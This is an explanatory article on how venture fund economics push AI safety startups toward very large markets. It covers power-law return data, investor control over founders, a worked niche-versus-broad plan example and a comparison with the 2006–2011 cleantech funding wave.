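# Venture capital returns and the pressure on AI safety startups to seek large markets

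## How venture funds make money and why they need very large companies

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. It suits businesses that must spend for years before they earn much. Some people who want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer have founded companies and taken this money. Their companies sell, for example, tools for seeing what happens inside a neural network, tests of what a model can do, or software that blocks attacks on AI systems. Such a company can be useful and profitable but still disappoint its investors if it stays small. This is mainly because of how a venture fund pays the people whose money it invests, rather than anything specific to AI.

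### Inside a fund

A venture fund is a pool of money with a life of about ten years. The firm that runs it raises the money from limited partners, which are pension funds, endowments, foundations, insurers and wealthy families. They commit a sum at the start and let the firm choose the companies. The firm buys most of its stakes in the first few years, then spends the remaining years supporting the companies and waiting to sell. Limited partners decide whether to commit to the firm's next fund based largely on how much cash they get back.

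The firm earns money from a management fee, usually 2% or more a year, and from carried interest, or carry, usually 20% of the profits (Othman, 2020, *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*). On a $500 million fund, a 2% fee comes to $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years if the rate never falls, which leaves $400 million for buying shares. If the limited partners hope to triple their money, they must receive $1.5 billion. Because the firm keeps a fifth of the profit, the fund has to collect $1.75 billion in all, more than four times what it paid for the shares.

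Each of those purchases is a minority stake. The fund normally buys preferred stock, which has rights that founders' and employees' common stock lacks, including the right to be paid first if the company sells for a low price. The stake is then diluted as the company sells new shares to raise more money. CRV's *Equity Dilution Explained*, a venture firm's guide for founders, gives the arithmetic. Founders with 8 million of a company's 10 million shares own 80%. If the company sells 2.5 million new shares to investors, the founders still have 8 million, but now out of 12.5 million, so they own 64%. The stake of every earlier investor who does not buy more shares also shrinks by a fifth. A fund that starts with 20% and buys nothing in three such rounds ends with 10.2%, so 10% at the end is a reasonable figure for the $500 million fund.

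Dilution affects founders most. In Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026*, the median founding team holds about 56% of the company after the seed round (the first sizeable one), 36% after the next round, Series A, and 16.1% by Series C. The report covers rounds from 2021 to 2025 among companies that use Carta's share-register software.

A venture fund's stake in a startup produces no cash until an exit, which Hunter, Saini and Zaman (2017) define in *Winning* as an acquisition or a stock-market listing. They note that investors generally lose money on a startup that never exits. They give the example of Peter Thiel, who bought 10% of Facebook for $500,000 in 2004 and sold the shares in 2012 for $1 billion, 2,000 times what he paid.

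### What the return data show

In the largest count of venture outcomes, about 65% of financings returned less than the sum invested. Only 10% returned five times the money or more, including 4% that returned ten times or more. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reported these results, which come from Correlation Ventures, a firm that chooses its investments with a statistical model. According to LifeSciVC, a blog on biotechnology investing, the sample covers 21,640 financings of US companies between 2004 and 2013, all in companies that had since listed, found a buyer or closed. This record is worse than the successful portfolio investors often describe, in which a third of the companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well.

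Levine, himself a venture investor, then used these averages to model a hypothetical fund. It invests $100 million in 20 companies and gets back about $206 million before fees, a return of roughly 10% a year. Almost $100 million of the proceeds comes from 4% of the companies, which in a fund of 20 is 0.8 of a company. A real fund can't have 0.8 of a success, and Levine estimates that a fund without one fails to return its investors' money after fees.

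Correlation's figures count financings, so a company that raised five rounds appears five times, and they exclude companies that were still private. The results were similar when Correlation repeated the analysis. Levine reported in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (2019) that almost two thirds of financings in the past decade had lost money and fewer than 4% had returned at least ten times the investment, despite a long rise in the markets.

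Horsley Bridge, a limited partner in hundreds of venture funds since 1985, has data on which investments produced the funds' returns. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) summarizes this data. About 6% of the investments, representing 4.5% of the dollars, generated about 60% of the returns. Investments that returned over ten times the money averaged around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in the very best. Those best funds also lost money on individual companies more often than the merely good ones, so an investor looking at this record would conclude that avoiding failures is a poor way to reach the top. The sample probably flatters the industry, because Dixon is a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Horsley Bridge picks its funds with care, but it is hard to see how that selection would create the pattern among the funds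 in the sample.

Othman's 2020 study used 1,808 pre-Series C investments made through AngelList, an online platform for startup investing. Each was at least a year old and had either exited or changed in value by June 2019. Among the investments that made money, 1% returned at least 22 times the money invested, and the best returned over 100 times. Othman then drew thousands of random portfolios of ten investments. The most common result was a small gain, well below the average of the whole pool, because most portfolios contained none of the few investments that raised the average. After fees on both, buying every investment in the pool would have beaten 74% of the random portfolios.

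### The power law, and the dispute over it

Othman and many venture investors describe this pattern with a power law. If X is the multiple an investment returns, and m is the level above which the pattern holds, then the chance of a multiple of at least x is

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^k, for x ≥ m.

The exponent k determines how quickly large outcomes become rare. Statisticians often quote α, the exponent of the probability density, which is k + 1. Othman estimated α at about 2.3 for the AngelList investments, so k is about 1.3. At that value, a multiple ten times larger is about 20 times rarer. A bell curve falls off far faster, and the rare outcomes here are large enough to account for much of the total proceeds. For a pure power law, the top 1% of investments produce about 35% of all proceeds when k = 1.3 and 66% when k = 1.1. Reaction Wheel (2015), a blog on venture investing, lists exponents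 for other quantities thought to follow power laws. Its figure for the populations of US cities, 2.308, is nearly the same as Othman's α for startups.

The exponent k also determines whether the mean is finite. The mean of a power law is m × k / (k − 1) when k is greater than 1, where m is the smallest possible outcome, and it is infinite when k is 1 or less. Actual returns are always finite, since no company can be worth more than the world economy. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of a sample keeps rising as the sample grows, and that the largest result so far mostly determines that average.

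The newsletter writer offsquare, in *On Power Laws*, describes a simple game that produces such a curve. A player's dollar doubles every round until a coin lands tails. The chance of lasting n rounds is 1/2^n and the payout is 2^n, so the payouts follow a power law with k exactly 1. Startup funding somewhat resembles this game because at each round a company either raises money at a higher price or drops out.

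Seed investments may have an α below 2. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, Othman (2019) found the most extreme returns at the seed stage, since startups grow fastest early and seed money has the longest time to compound. By this account, an investor who misses the best seed deal faces "theoretically infinite" regret. In *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, Koh and Othman (2020) looked at the portfolios of more than 10,000 AngelList investors and found that mean returns rose by about 0.07 percentage points a year with each additional company, which fits a very heavy tail. Othman later narrowed the claim in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (2025), explaining that α falls below 2 only for "credible" deals. As startups become less credible, their prices drop, but their chances of a huge exit drop faster.

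Other researchers doubt that the curve is a power law. Cochrane (2004), in *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital*, fitted venture returns with a lognormal distribution, which results when a company's value goes through many independent random percentage changes. A lognormal is also very skewed, but its far tail is thinner than a power law's and its mean is always finite. Cochrane also corrected for a bias that affects most of this literature. Outsiders tend to learn what a company is worth when it raises money, is sold or goes public, so successes are easier to observe than failures.

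Othman compared a lognormal distribution with a heavier-tailed one. The lognormal fit the AngelList data closely up to returns of about 10 times, then dropped too quickly, making a return of over 100 times virtually impossible. This is decent evidence for the heavier tail, but the two curves diverge where there are the fewest observations, and many of the values were based on a company's latest funding round, not cash proceeds.

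The choice of curve matters little to a founder who is asking a fund for money. Correlation's counts and Horsley Bridge's 60% don't depend on any curve, and under either curve most investments lose money or roughly break even while a few earn enough to make up for the rest. The choice matters more to an investor deciding how much to favor very large outcomes. Someone who believes in the heaviest tail will give up a likely, middling success for a small chance at an enormous one, with no obvious point at which to stop making that trade. The lognormal sets some limit on it.

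### How large is large enough

Investors apply this reasoning as a test for individual companies. Othman quotes Thiel's version: "Only pick investments that can return your whole fund." An exit that does this is called a fund-returning exit, and how large it must be depends on the size of the fund and the stake the fund will hold at exit.

The $500 million fund that owns 10% of a company at exit needs that company to be worth $5 billion. If buyers value the company at ten times its yearly revenue, a generous but familiar price for a fast-growing software company, it needs $500 million in yearly revenue. If it can win a tenth of its market, customers must spend $5 billion a year on that kind of product. This $5 billion is the addressable market, and the need for it to be so large is why the market size slide matters so much in a pitch to investors.

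| Fund size | Exit that returns the fund once, at a 10% stake | Yearly sales, at ten times revenue | Yearly market, at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $500 million | $5 billion | $500 million | $5 billion |
| $3 billion | $30 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |

Every figure in the table scales with the size of the fund, so the same startup can be an excellent prospect for one investor and pointless for another. Suppose a company that tests AI models sells for $300 million, and a fund that owns 10% receives $30 million. That is 30% of what a $100 million fund needs to pay back its investors, but only 6% of what a $500 million fund needs. A founding team that still held the 16.1% in Carta's data would receive about $48 million, if no investor had a prior claim on the sale price. *The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025), a study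 of more than 15,000 seed investments, argues that writing a small check takes almost as much work as writing a large one, and that a small check that triples adds almost nothing to the fund's returns.

Changing the assumptions can shift the threshold a lot. A fund that keeps a 20% stake needs an exit half as large. A company that relies on expert labor has a lower gross margin than a software firm, meaning it keeps less of each dollar of revenue after the cost of doing the work. Buyers may pay only five times revenue for such a company, which doubles the sales it needs. A company that can take half of its market needs a market only a fifth as large as the table gives. Founders in a narrow field probably have the most reason to argue about market share.

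To triple its investors' money, the $500 million fund must collect $1.75 billion. If it owns 10% of each company at exit, its exits must total $17.5 billion. Few investments return the whole fund even once. In the podcast episode *Is Venture Capital Entirely Based on Luck?*, David Clark of VenCap, which has invested in venture funds since the 1980s, said that about 1% of investments by early-stage funds do, and 1.6% of those by growth funds, which buy into older companies.

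A higher price for the first investment means the company must become even larger. Tremendous' *Why Seed Rounds at $40 Million Will Be Bad Investments* (2025), a post on an angel investor's personal blog, uses the example of a fund of 35 companies that aims for 15% a year, or about four times its money in a decade. If one company supplies nearly all of the gain, that company must grow 280-fold, which is 35 × 4, doubled to allow for the fund's stake shrinking by half. A company valued at $40 million in its seed round would have to reach about $11 billion, and the post concludes that it needs $1 billion of recurring yearly revenue within ten years.

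The calculation is correct given its assumptions, but past data do not show that expensive seed rounds did worse. Othman's 2025 study of "consensus" rounds found no relation between entry price and the chance of a tenfold return in more than 6,000 first financings from 2015 to 2021. However, the study ranked prices within each year, and its most recent rounds came before the current AI boom.

In *The Myth of the VC Power Law*, the investor Nada (2026) accepts that a few companies produce an outsized share of all venture gains. But Nada argues, against the usual industry account, that a fund needs enough exits that are large relative to its own size, not one of the ten largest exits in history. This seems right and agrees with the table. A small fund can do very well on companies that a large fund would ignore. Sourcery's *Breaking Carta's VC Fund Performance*, which covers Carta's data through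 2024, notes that among top-decile funds, the smaller ones tend to have the highest multiples, although Clark doubts that small funds do better in general.

Small funds have limits too. An article in LA TechWatch describes a manager with $10 million, who could lead one or two Series A rounds and would then depend entirely on those companies. A manager with $1 billion would need 500 deals to invest it in $2 million checks, and so has to write large checks to older companies. Many businesses fall short of what even a small fund needs. Chen's *Why startups are hard* concludes that venture capital is the wrong way to finance the vast majority of new companies, many of which aim at smaller markets or slower growth.

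### Funds and AI money in 2026

Most venture funds are small, but larger funds hold most of the money. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) covers 2,775 funds that closed between 2017 and March 2026. About 89% are smaller than $100 million, and the rest hold 54% of the capital.

Money is more concentrated in large funds across the US market as a whole. According to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey by a data firm and the industry's trade association, US funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Funds of $500 million or more made up 6.0% of the funds but raised 78.1% of the money. A founder looking for investors will therefore meet many for whom a $1 billion exit is enough, but more than three quarters of the new money is in funds that need an exit of at least $5 billion on the same assumptions.

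PitchBook and NVCA's *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that 16 funds of $1 billion or more closed in the first half of 2026. They raised $49.5 billion in total, far more than the $27.5 billion that funds of that size raised in all of 2025. Three firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital, took in 48.1% of all the money that US venture funds raised in those six months. The 16 funds average about $3.1 billion, which puts them near the bottom row of the table. Eight of the 15 leading private companies listed in the same survey were last valued at more than $30 billion. Funds this large put much of their money into late rounds, where they seek smaller multiples on bigger sums, so they depend less on any single early bet. They also invest early, and PitchBook and NVCA observe that a large fund can afford to pay a high price at the start to secure a sizeable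 stake before valuations climb.

Venture funds now put most of their money into AI. Its share of US venture investment was 50.9% in 2024 and 65.4% in 2025, according to NVCA's yearbook (2026). PitchBook and NVCA put it at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in US companies in the first nine months of 2026. Much of this money went to a few companies. The *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that five of them received $195.6 billion in the first quarter. The boom makes it easier for an AI safety startup to raise money, but investors may also compare the startup with Anthropic, which raised money in the second quarter at a valuation of $965 billion.

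Exits have been as uneven as the theory suggests. US venture-backed companies made 874 exits in the first half of 2026, with a combined value of about $2.19 trillion. The listing of the rocket company SpaceX, in which most funds had no share, accounted for $1.7 trillion of that.

Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026) puts the median fund started in 2017 at 1.89 times the money paid in, counting both cash paid out and the paper value of what the fund still holds. The threshold was 2.53 times for the top quarter of funds and 4.08 times for the top tenth. Fewer than 20% of funds from 2017 and 2018 had paid back in cash what their limited partners put in by March 2026. The median fund from 2021 was lower, at 1.12 times in July, according to AngelList's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026). Clark's analysis of more than 1,900 funds raised between 2000 and 2019, reported in SaaStr's *How Hard It Is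 to Be a Great VC*, found that 64% had failed to double their investors' money and 22% had lost some of it.

Limited partners have responded by committing money to firms they already know. Firms on their fourth fund or later took 88.2% of the money that US funds raised in the first nine months of 2026. Only 81 first-time funds closed, a pace that would make the 2026 total the lowest in a decade. They raised an average of about $60 million, so a company worth $600 million could have returned an entire fund of that size.

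## How investors' needs reach founders' decisions

A fund that needs a $5 billion exit can influence founders' decisions both before and after it invests, even though it owns only a minority of the company's shares and the founders run the business. Investors can turn down companies with small markets, and founders who expect this can change their plans before they pitch. Once investors have put money in, they may hold a board seat and some vetoes. They also decide whether to invest more when that money runs out, and in some companies they can replace the founder.

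Selection and pressure could each produce a group of venture-backed companies that all aim at large markets. With selection, investors pick people who already wanted to build something huge, so venture money affects which safety companies grow but doesn't change anyone's plans. With pressure, a founder drops or alters a plan because of an investor. The difference matters a lot to a founder who wants to make AI safer, but most of the research on venture investors wasn't designed to detect it.

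### Which companies get chosen

In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. For each company it funds, the average firm considers about 100, meets the managers of 28, discusses 10 among its partners and investigates about five in detail. Nearly three quarters of the companies therefore drop out before anyone from the firm has met their managers, when the investor presumably knows little beyond a short description of the business.

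The survey also covered what investors look for. 95% of firms called the founding team important, and 47% called it the most important factor. The market was important to 68% but most important to only 8%, behind the company's fit with the fund (14%), the product (13%) and the business model (10%). Venture investors could still care above all about market size, because those who only consider companies with large markets would choose among them on other grounds and would probably answer the survey this way. The question was also about the market in general, not only its size.

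Firms with larger funds were more likely to rank the market first (11%, against 5% of firms with smaller funds). That fits the arithmetic of large funds, although similar shares of both groups (67% and 70%) listed the market as important at all. Early-stage investors who set a target multiple wanted 7.5 times their money on average, and late-stage investors 3.2 times.

The survey relies on investors' descriptions of themselves. Response rates ranged from 37% among University of Chicago business school alumni to 4% on the largest mailing list, and the median respondent placed their previous fund in the top quarter. Either successful investors were more likely to reply or some respondents overstated their funds' performance. But the firms in the sample manage 63% of US venture assets, so the answers describe a large part of the industry.

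*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) reports an experiment on how investors behave. In the summer of 2013, the researchers sent about 17,000 emails featuring 21 real startups to nearly 4,500 investors on AngelList. Each email described the business idea and its potential market. The researchers randomly varied whether it also included information about the founding team, the company's sales or user growth, and its existing investors, and they recorded whether the recipient chose to learn more about the company on the site.

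Information about the team made the average investor more likely to do so. The other two kinds had no significant effect, except on the least experienced investors, who responded to all three. Investors who knew the startup's industry cared about the team as much as the others did. Bernstein's explanation, in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, is that an investor may be able to judge an idea but still needs someone else to carry it out.

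Because the information each recipient saw was randomized, the experiment is good evidence that information about founders causes interest. It doesn't test whether investors prefer large markets, since the researchers never varied the market description. It also ends before anyone has invested, so it provides no evidence about pressure on founders. Most recipients were individuals investing their own money, so they didn't need to earn returns for a fund. In the published version, *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) disclose that Laws was AngelList's chief operating officer and that the company ran the test to improve its emails.

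### Founders who plan for the pitch

Founders know long before they pitch that investors will expect a slide on market size. Suppose a team can test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge, and perhaps a dozen companies would pay for that. The team can present the tests as the first product of a company that will one day check all the AI software businesses use. This does little harm if only the slide changes, but investors who accept the slide will expect the company to hire for the larger market and reach it on schedule.

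*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a post from the consulting company AE Studio that supports venture funding for safety work, concedes that "entrepreneurs will focus on what investors pay attention to" because founders need money to keep their companies running. It calls for investors with longer time horizons, so that founders who try to please them will work on more ambitious technical problems.

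This channel may well be the most important one for safety startups, and it is the hardest to observe because nobody records the plans founders drop before fundraising. It also makes selection harder to distinguish from pressure, since founders can change their plans to suit investors without ever having spoken to one.

### Boards and vetoes

The investor who puts the most money into a round usually gets the right to appoint a director. According to *Risk-Seeking Governance*, a law review article by Broughman and Wansley (2023), directors see the accounts, hear regular progress reports, and approve large share grants, major commercial deals and changes to the business plan. Investors often also negotiate vetoes, including the right to block a sale below a certain price, so a founder may be unable to accept a good offer from a buyer.

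In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, board control was among the terms investors were least willing to negotiate. The investors spent about 18 hours of a 55-hour week working with companies they had already funded, and 87% said they gave strategic guidance, though the survey did not cover what that guidance was.

Broughman and Wansley give one example from Zenefits, an insurance startup. Its chief executive told a director from Andreessen Horowitz that the company planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The director replied that the target should be five times higher and told the company to "start focusing on going big here." Zenefits later got into trouble for letting unlicensed staff sell insurance. The director was clearly pressing the company to grow faster, but in a market the founder had already chosen.

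Investors' formal control has weakened. They controlled 37.3% of boards after the Series A round in 2002 and 10.1% in 2017. The average stake that outside investors bought in that round fell from 46% in 2002 to 30% in 2019. A founder can probably ignore a director's advice for longer today than twenty years ago, at least until the company needs more money.

### The next round

Investors rarely fund a whole business plan at once. They provide enough money for 12 to 24 months and agree with the founders on milestones to reach by then. One study that Broughman and Wansley cite found a median of 14 months between rounds. Investors have no duty to invest again, and if they decline, other investors will wonder why, since the existing ones know the company best. A founder who disagrees with the investors about which market to enter will soon have to ask them for money or for a recommendation.

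Investors have less influence over a company once its sales cover its costs. They can no longer threaten to withhold funds, so they have only their contractual rights. A safety company with a few steady customers and low costs may therefore have more freedom than a better-funded rival that loses money each month.

Investors can lose interest even in a profitable company. Trados, a maker of translation software, earned a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million at the end of 2004. When its chief executive asked the board for $4 million to expand into a neighboring market, the venture investors on the board were unenthusiastic. A director from the venture firm Sequoia had written to colleagues, "I am not spending a lot of time on this investment," and wanted to sell. A sale would probably bring about $60 million. Investors had the right to the first $57.9 million, which would leave roughly $2.1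 million for holders of common stock. The investors had given up hope of a very large exit, and they pushed for a sale instead of expansion. Investors in a safety startup with modest profits could be just as impatient.

### Replacing the founder

Investors can change a company's plan most directly by replacing the founder who runs it. In a study from the mid-1990s that Broughman and Wansley cite, 40% of founding chief executives at young technology firms lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years, according to newer figures from the economist Michael Ewens. The two samples differ, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but a decline is consistent with how venture firms now advertise themselves. Founders Fund, for example, has said it will not remove founders at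 all.

Hellmann and Puri found in 2002 that companies with venture money were more than twice as likely to change their chief executive as companies without it. Some of that gap is probably selection, because fast-growing companies attract investors and also outgrow their first managers. Ewens and Marx later found evidence that replacing founders improves companies' performance and raises the chance of a stock-market listing or an attractive sale.

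These studies are strong evidence that investors have used their power to replace founders. The figures don't record why each founder left, so we can't tell from them how many had resisted pursuing a larger market. Pressure may also be high where few founders are replaced, since a founder who fears losing the job may give in first.

Some evidence also goes against the idea that investors push companies into new markets. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg followed 50 venture-backed companies from their business plans to their stock-market listings. According to a summary by Bernstein and colleagues, the companies' lines of business stayed stable while many of their managers changed. If investors routinely made companies abandon their original market, this sample should show it. But the sample includes only companies that went public, so it leaves out those that changed direction and then failed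 or were sold. Founders also often write business plans for investors, so some may have adjusted their choice of market before the plan was written.

### Why investors want more risk than founders do

Broughman and Wansley think that venture investors want companies to take more risk and that founders are reluctant to. Their view of risk reverses the standard academic account, which treats investors as monitors who sit on boards to stop founders from wasting money or taking reckless gambles.

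A venture fund owns stakes in many companies, and its limited partners own many other assets, so one failure costs them little. A founder has one company, which often accounts for most of the founder's wealth and several years of work. About three quarters of founders receive nothing at exit, according to a study the article cites. The venture firm's pay widens this difference in exposure to failure, because the firm takes a share of the fund's profits but does not share its losses.

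Broughman and Wansley illustrate this with a company that needs $20 million in two rounds. The founder can choose a cautious strategy, which leads to an exit of between $12 million and $75 million, averaging $33 million. The founder can instead choose a risky strategy, which produces nothing half the time and otherwise $50 million or $150 million, averaging $50 million. They measure the founder's satisfaction by the square root of the money received, so four times the money is only twice as satisfying.

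The type of stock the investors hold changes which strategy the founder prefers, without anyone having to give an order. If they hold common stock, as the founder does, the founder prefers the cautious strategy. Participating preferred stock returns the investors' $20 million first and then gives them a share of the rest. The founder then prefers the risky strategy, because most of the cautious exits would leave the founder with little or nothing.

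But the contract also leaves the founder with a great deal of risk. If the investor will not replace the founder, the risky strategy pays the founder $30 million on average, yet the founder would trade it for a guaranteed $12.75 million. The investor could also agree to buy $2 million of the founder's shares at the second round, provided the company is doing well. The average payout would still be $30 million, but the founder would value the arrangement at about $15.2 million. The investor loses nothing on average if it buys the shares at a fair price.

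The article describes the relationship as an unwritten bargain. Founders pursue very fast growth, sometimes at a loss on each sale or in defiance of regulators. In return, investors let them sell some shares early, keep them in charge when things go badly, and help them move on if the company fails, for example to a job with a buyer. Investors also rarely sue founders or criticize them in public. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said in 2021 that half of Series A and B deals let founders sell some of their shares.

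The argument from diversification seems sound. The bargain is harder to verify because nobody writes it down, and much of the evidence comes from famous cases such as Uber and WeWork. Broughman and Wansley say they chose the numbers in their model so that investors who monitor founders would compete closely with those who befriend them. Participating preferred stock has become less common since 2008. With the more common kind, investors must choose between getting their money back and taking their share of the sale price, which can discourage risk-taking when the expected price is near the point where they would switch from one to the other.

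According to the article, people outside the bargain, including employees and the public, bear risks without compensation. In AI safety, these outsiders would include the people the product was meant to protect.

### A niche plan and a broad plan

Suppose the founder of a safety startup must choose between two plans. The niche plan is to build a specialized testing tool for AI developers, with a 50% chance of a $150 million exit. The broad plan is to build a general platform for companies that use AI, with a 5% chance of a $5 billion exit. Either plan pays nothing if it fails. At exit, the investor would own 10% of the company and the founder 25%.

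| | Niche plan | Broad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average exit value | $75 million | $250 million |
| Investor's average payout | $7.5 million | $25 million |
| Founder's average payout | $18.75 million | $62.5 million |
| Certain sum the founder would accept instead | $9.4 million | $3.1 million |

The last row uses the same square-root rule as the model above. If a plan pays the founder X with probability p, a certain sum c is worth as much to the founder when √c = p√X, so c = p²X. On average, the broad plan pays both the investor and the founder more than three times as much as the niche plan. But a founder with no other wealth values the niche plan three times as highly as the broad one, because the broad plan has a 95% chance of paying nothing.

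The investor can spread that risk. Suppose the $500 million fund owns 10% of 20 such companies. If all 20 follow the niche plan and succeed, the fund collects $300 million and still loses money. If all 20 follow the broad plan and their outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and a single success pays the fund $500 million. The niche plan could suit a small fund that pays a low price. A fund that bought each stake for $2 million would spend $40 million and collect $150 million on average, almost four times its money. But even that fund would earn more on average if the founders chose the broad plan.

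The investor prefers the broad plan if its chance of success is above 1.5%, but the founder needs a chance of at least 8.7%. If both put the chance between those figures, they will disagree about the plan even though they share the same forecast. In practice nobody can distinguish a 1% chance of building a $5 billion company from a 5% chance with much confidence, so an honest disagreement about the odds could matter as much as the difference in attitudes to risk.

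The founder's choice also depends on their other wealth. Under the same rule, a founder who already had about $20 million would be roughly indifferent between the plans. Letting founders sell some shares early is therefore useful to investors, because a founder with savings can judge plans more as investors do.

Now suppose the founder also cares about safety, and believes that the testing tool would prevent harm while the general platform would not. The cautious founder in the table, who already preferred the niche plan, now has another reason to choose it. A founder who is indifferent to financial risk would choose the broad plan for the money alone, and would switch only if the safety benefit of a successful niche plan were worth more than $87.5 million to them. Someone who intends to give the proceeds to safety research might be close to indifferent, since the tenth million dollars can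 do nearly as much good as the first.

None of this changes the investor's payouts. An investor who cared about safety could back the niche plan, but would have to value its success at more than $35 million beyond the financial return. A fund manager who did so would be spending the limited partners' money on a benefit that goes mostly to other people. The founder and the investor can therefore agree about every fact, including how much the tool would improve safety, and still prefer different plans.

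The example is simplified. A broad plan usually needs more funding rounds, which would dilute both stakes, and a company can sometimes start with the niche tool and expand later. A general platform might also improve safety by reaching more users, and a founder who believes that has much less reason to disagree with investors.

### The argument over safety startups

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether venture funding suits the field. Skeptics describe a gradual process more often than an investor's ultimatum. In their account, a founder in a hurry builds a product before setting up a board that shares the company's purpose. The product sells, the company hires people to sell more of it, and the new staff care more about what AI can do than about its dangers. After a few years it is unclear whether the company still works on safety. Skeptics therefore advise founders to settle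 the board and the legal form in writing before they raise money. Some add that founders, who have only one company, copy the risk appetite of investors who hold many, which is close to the argument in Broughman and Wansley.

*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* makes the opposite case. Alignment here means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The post argues that investors can supply money that charities don't have, and will pay for speculative experiments if success would make them rich. Paying customers also tell a founder whether the work is useful, which is often hard to judge in alignment research. The post accepts that some safety companies may drift into making AI more powerful, but argues that their contribution would be negligible compared with the enormous effort already going into that.

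That last argument is reasonable for a small company, but it addresses only part of the worry. Even if a safety company that turns into an ordinary AI company does little direct harm, the field loses the safety work its staff would otherwise have done. The post also reports a survey of more than one hundred alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing AI's capabilities. This suggests that researchers tolerate some of the risk, but it has little bearing on whether venture investors would increase it.

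The post suggests that safety startups could each put a small amount of equity into a shared trust, so that every founder gains if any of the companies becomes very valuable. This would give founders some of the diversification that funds have and make it easier for them to attempt research that will probably fail. It would also make them more willing to choose the broad plan in the worked example. However, it wouldn't make a small market more attractive to investors.

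Others reply to the skeptics that too few safety startups are known to have drifted from their purpose to call it a pattern, and that nonprofits, which have to please their donors, can drift too. This seems a fair objection to the view that drift is the normal outcome. The small number of known cases is less reassuring, though, because most venture-backed safety startups are young and a company that quietly changes its purpose has no reason to announce it. To measure the effect of venture money, someone would need to take similar companies, including some that never raised any, and compare their plans before any fundraising with what they did several years later.

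Anthropic is the case both sides cite most readily. Critics see it as the clearest example of drift because it began as a safety company and now builds some of the most capable AI models in the world. Its defenders answer that its position has given it influence, which it has used to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Even if the critics are right, it is unclear how far the example applies to a startup that sells tests or security software, since a testing company does not need the vast sums that Anthropic needs to train its models.

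## Clean energy startups, 2006 to 2011: a mission-driven field that did not fit venture capital

Between 2006 and 2011, venture investors put more than $25 billion into clean energy startups, known as cleantech, and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). The companies made solar panels, batteries, biofuels and energy-saving software. They could easily show investors a large market because fuel prices were rising and governments were subsidizing renewable energy. In 2007 John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins called green technology "bigger than the Internet." The losses suggest that a large market does little for a venture fund if the companies can't earn much in it.

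### What the return study measured

Gaddy and colleagues used CrunchBase, a database of startups, to find companies that raised a Series A round between 2006 and 2011. They compared cleantech with software and medical technology, and estimated what the Series A investors had received by the end of 2014.

The database rarely records how much of a company an investor still owned at exit, so the researchers assumed 12% and tested a range from 8% to 16%. At 12%, an investor who put $10 million into a company that later sold for $200 million would receive $24 million, or 2.4 times the investment. That is a return of about 19% a year if the sale comes after five years, or about 9% if it comes after ten.

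About nine in ten companies had neither exited nor closed. The researchers counted those that had gone three years without raising money as worthless, and left out the rest because their outcomes were still unknown. When a buyer hadn't disclosed the price, they assumed that investors got exactly their money back. This is probably generous, since investors like to advertise good sales.

More than 90% of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 failed to return their Series A investors' money. Results varied greatly by type of company.

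| What the company did | Returned per dollar of Series A money |
|---|---|
| Developed new materials, chemicals or processes | about $0.17 |
| Combined existing hardware in new ways | $0.05 |
| Sold energy software, or devices that rely on it | about $3.50 |
| Financed or installed proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other, such as recycling and energy audits | $0.20 |

Companies with new materials and processes lost the most, over $600 million of Series A money. Several of them, including Solyndra, tried to replace silicon in solar panels and could not match the scale of companies making ordinary panels. Hardware companies lost another $500 million. One of them, Better Place, raised nearly $1 billion in total for electric cars and a charging network before it went bankrupt. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the study, also concludes that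 companies developing new hardware, materials or processes used the most capital and returned the least.

The figure for software depends on very few companies. Google bought Nest, a maker of self-adjusting thermostats, for $3.2 billion in 2014. The cleantech companies funded in 2010 returned 45% a year with Nest included and lost 23% a year without it. The study leaves out Tesla, which raised its Series A in 2004 and returned roughly 26 times that money, on the same 12% assumption, when it went public in 2010.

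The three-year rule may also make cleantech look worse than it was. About a fifth of the companies that eventually exited or raised more money took longer than three years, and companies with slow technology were probably more likely to do so. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates has later data from funds' own accounts, using a broader definition of cleantech that includes water and waste companies. In its *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* (2026), early-stage investments first made between 2005 and 2009 had returned 60 cents on the dollar in cash by the end of 2025, with another 10 cents of value remaining. That is a smaller loss than in the study, but still a loss after more than 15 years.

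### Slow, expensive and hard to sell

The financial crisis, cheap natural gas and a glut of Chinese solar panels all hurt these companies. Gaddy and colleagues think most would have failed anyway, and they give four reasons why companies based on new science were a poor match for venture funds. The science took longer to work out than the three to five years investors wanted to wait. The companies often needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. They sold commodities such as fuel and electricity, so they had to match the price of established producers and had little left for research. The large energy companies that might have bought them rarely wanted to, or wouldn't pay extra for future growth.

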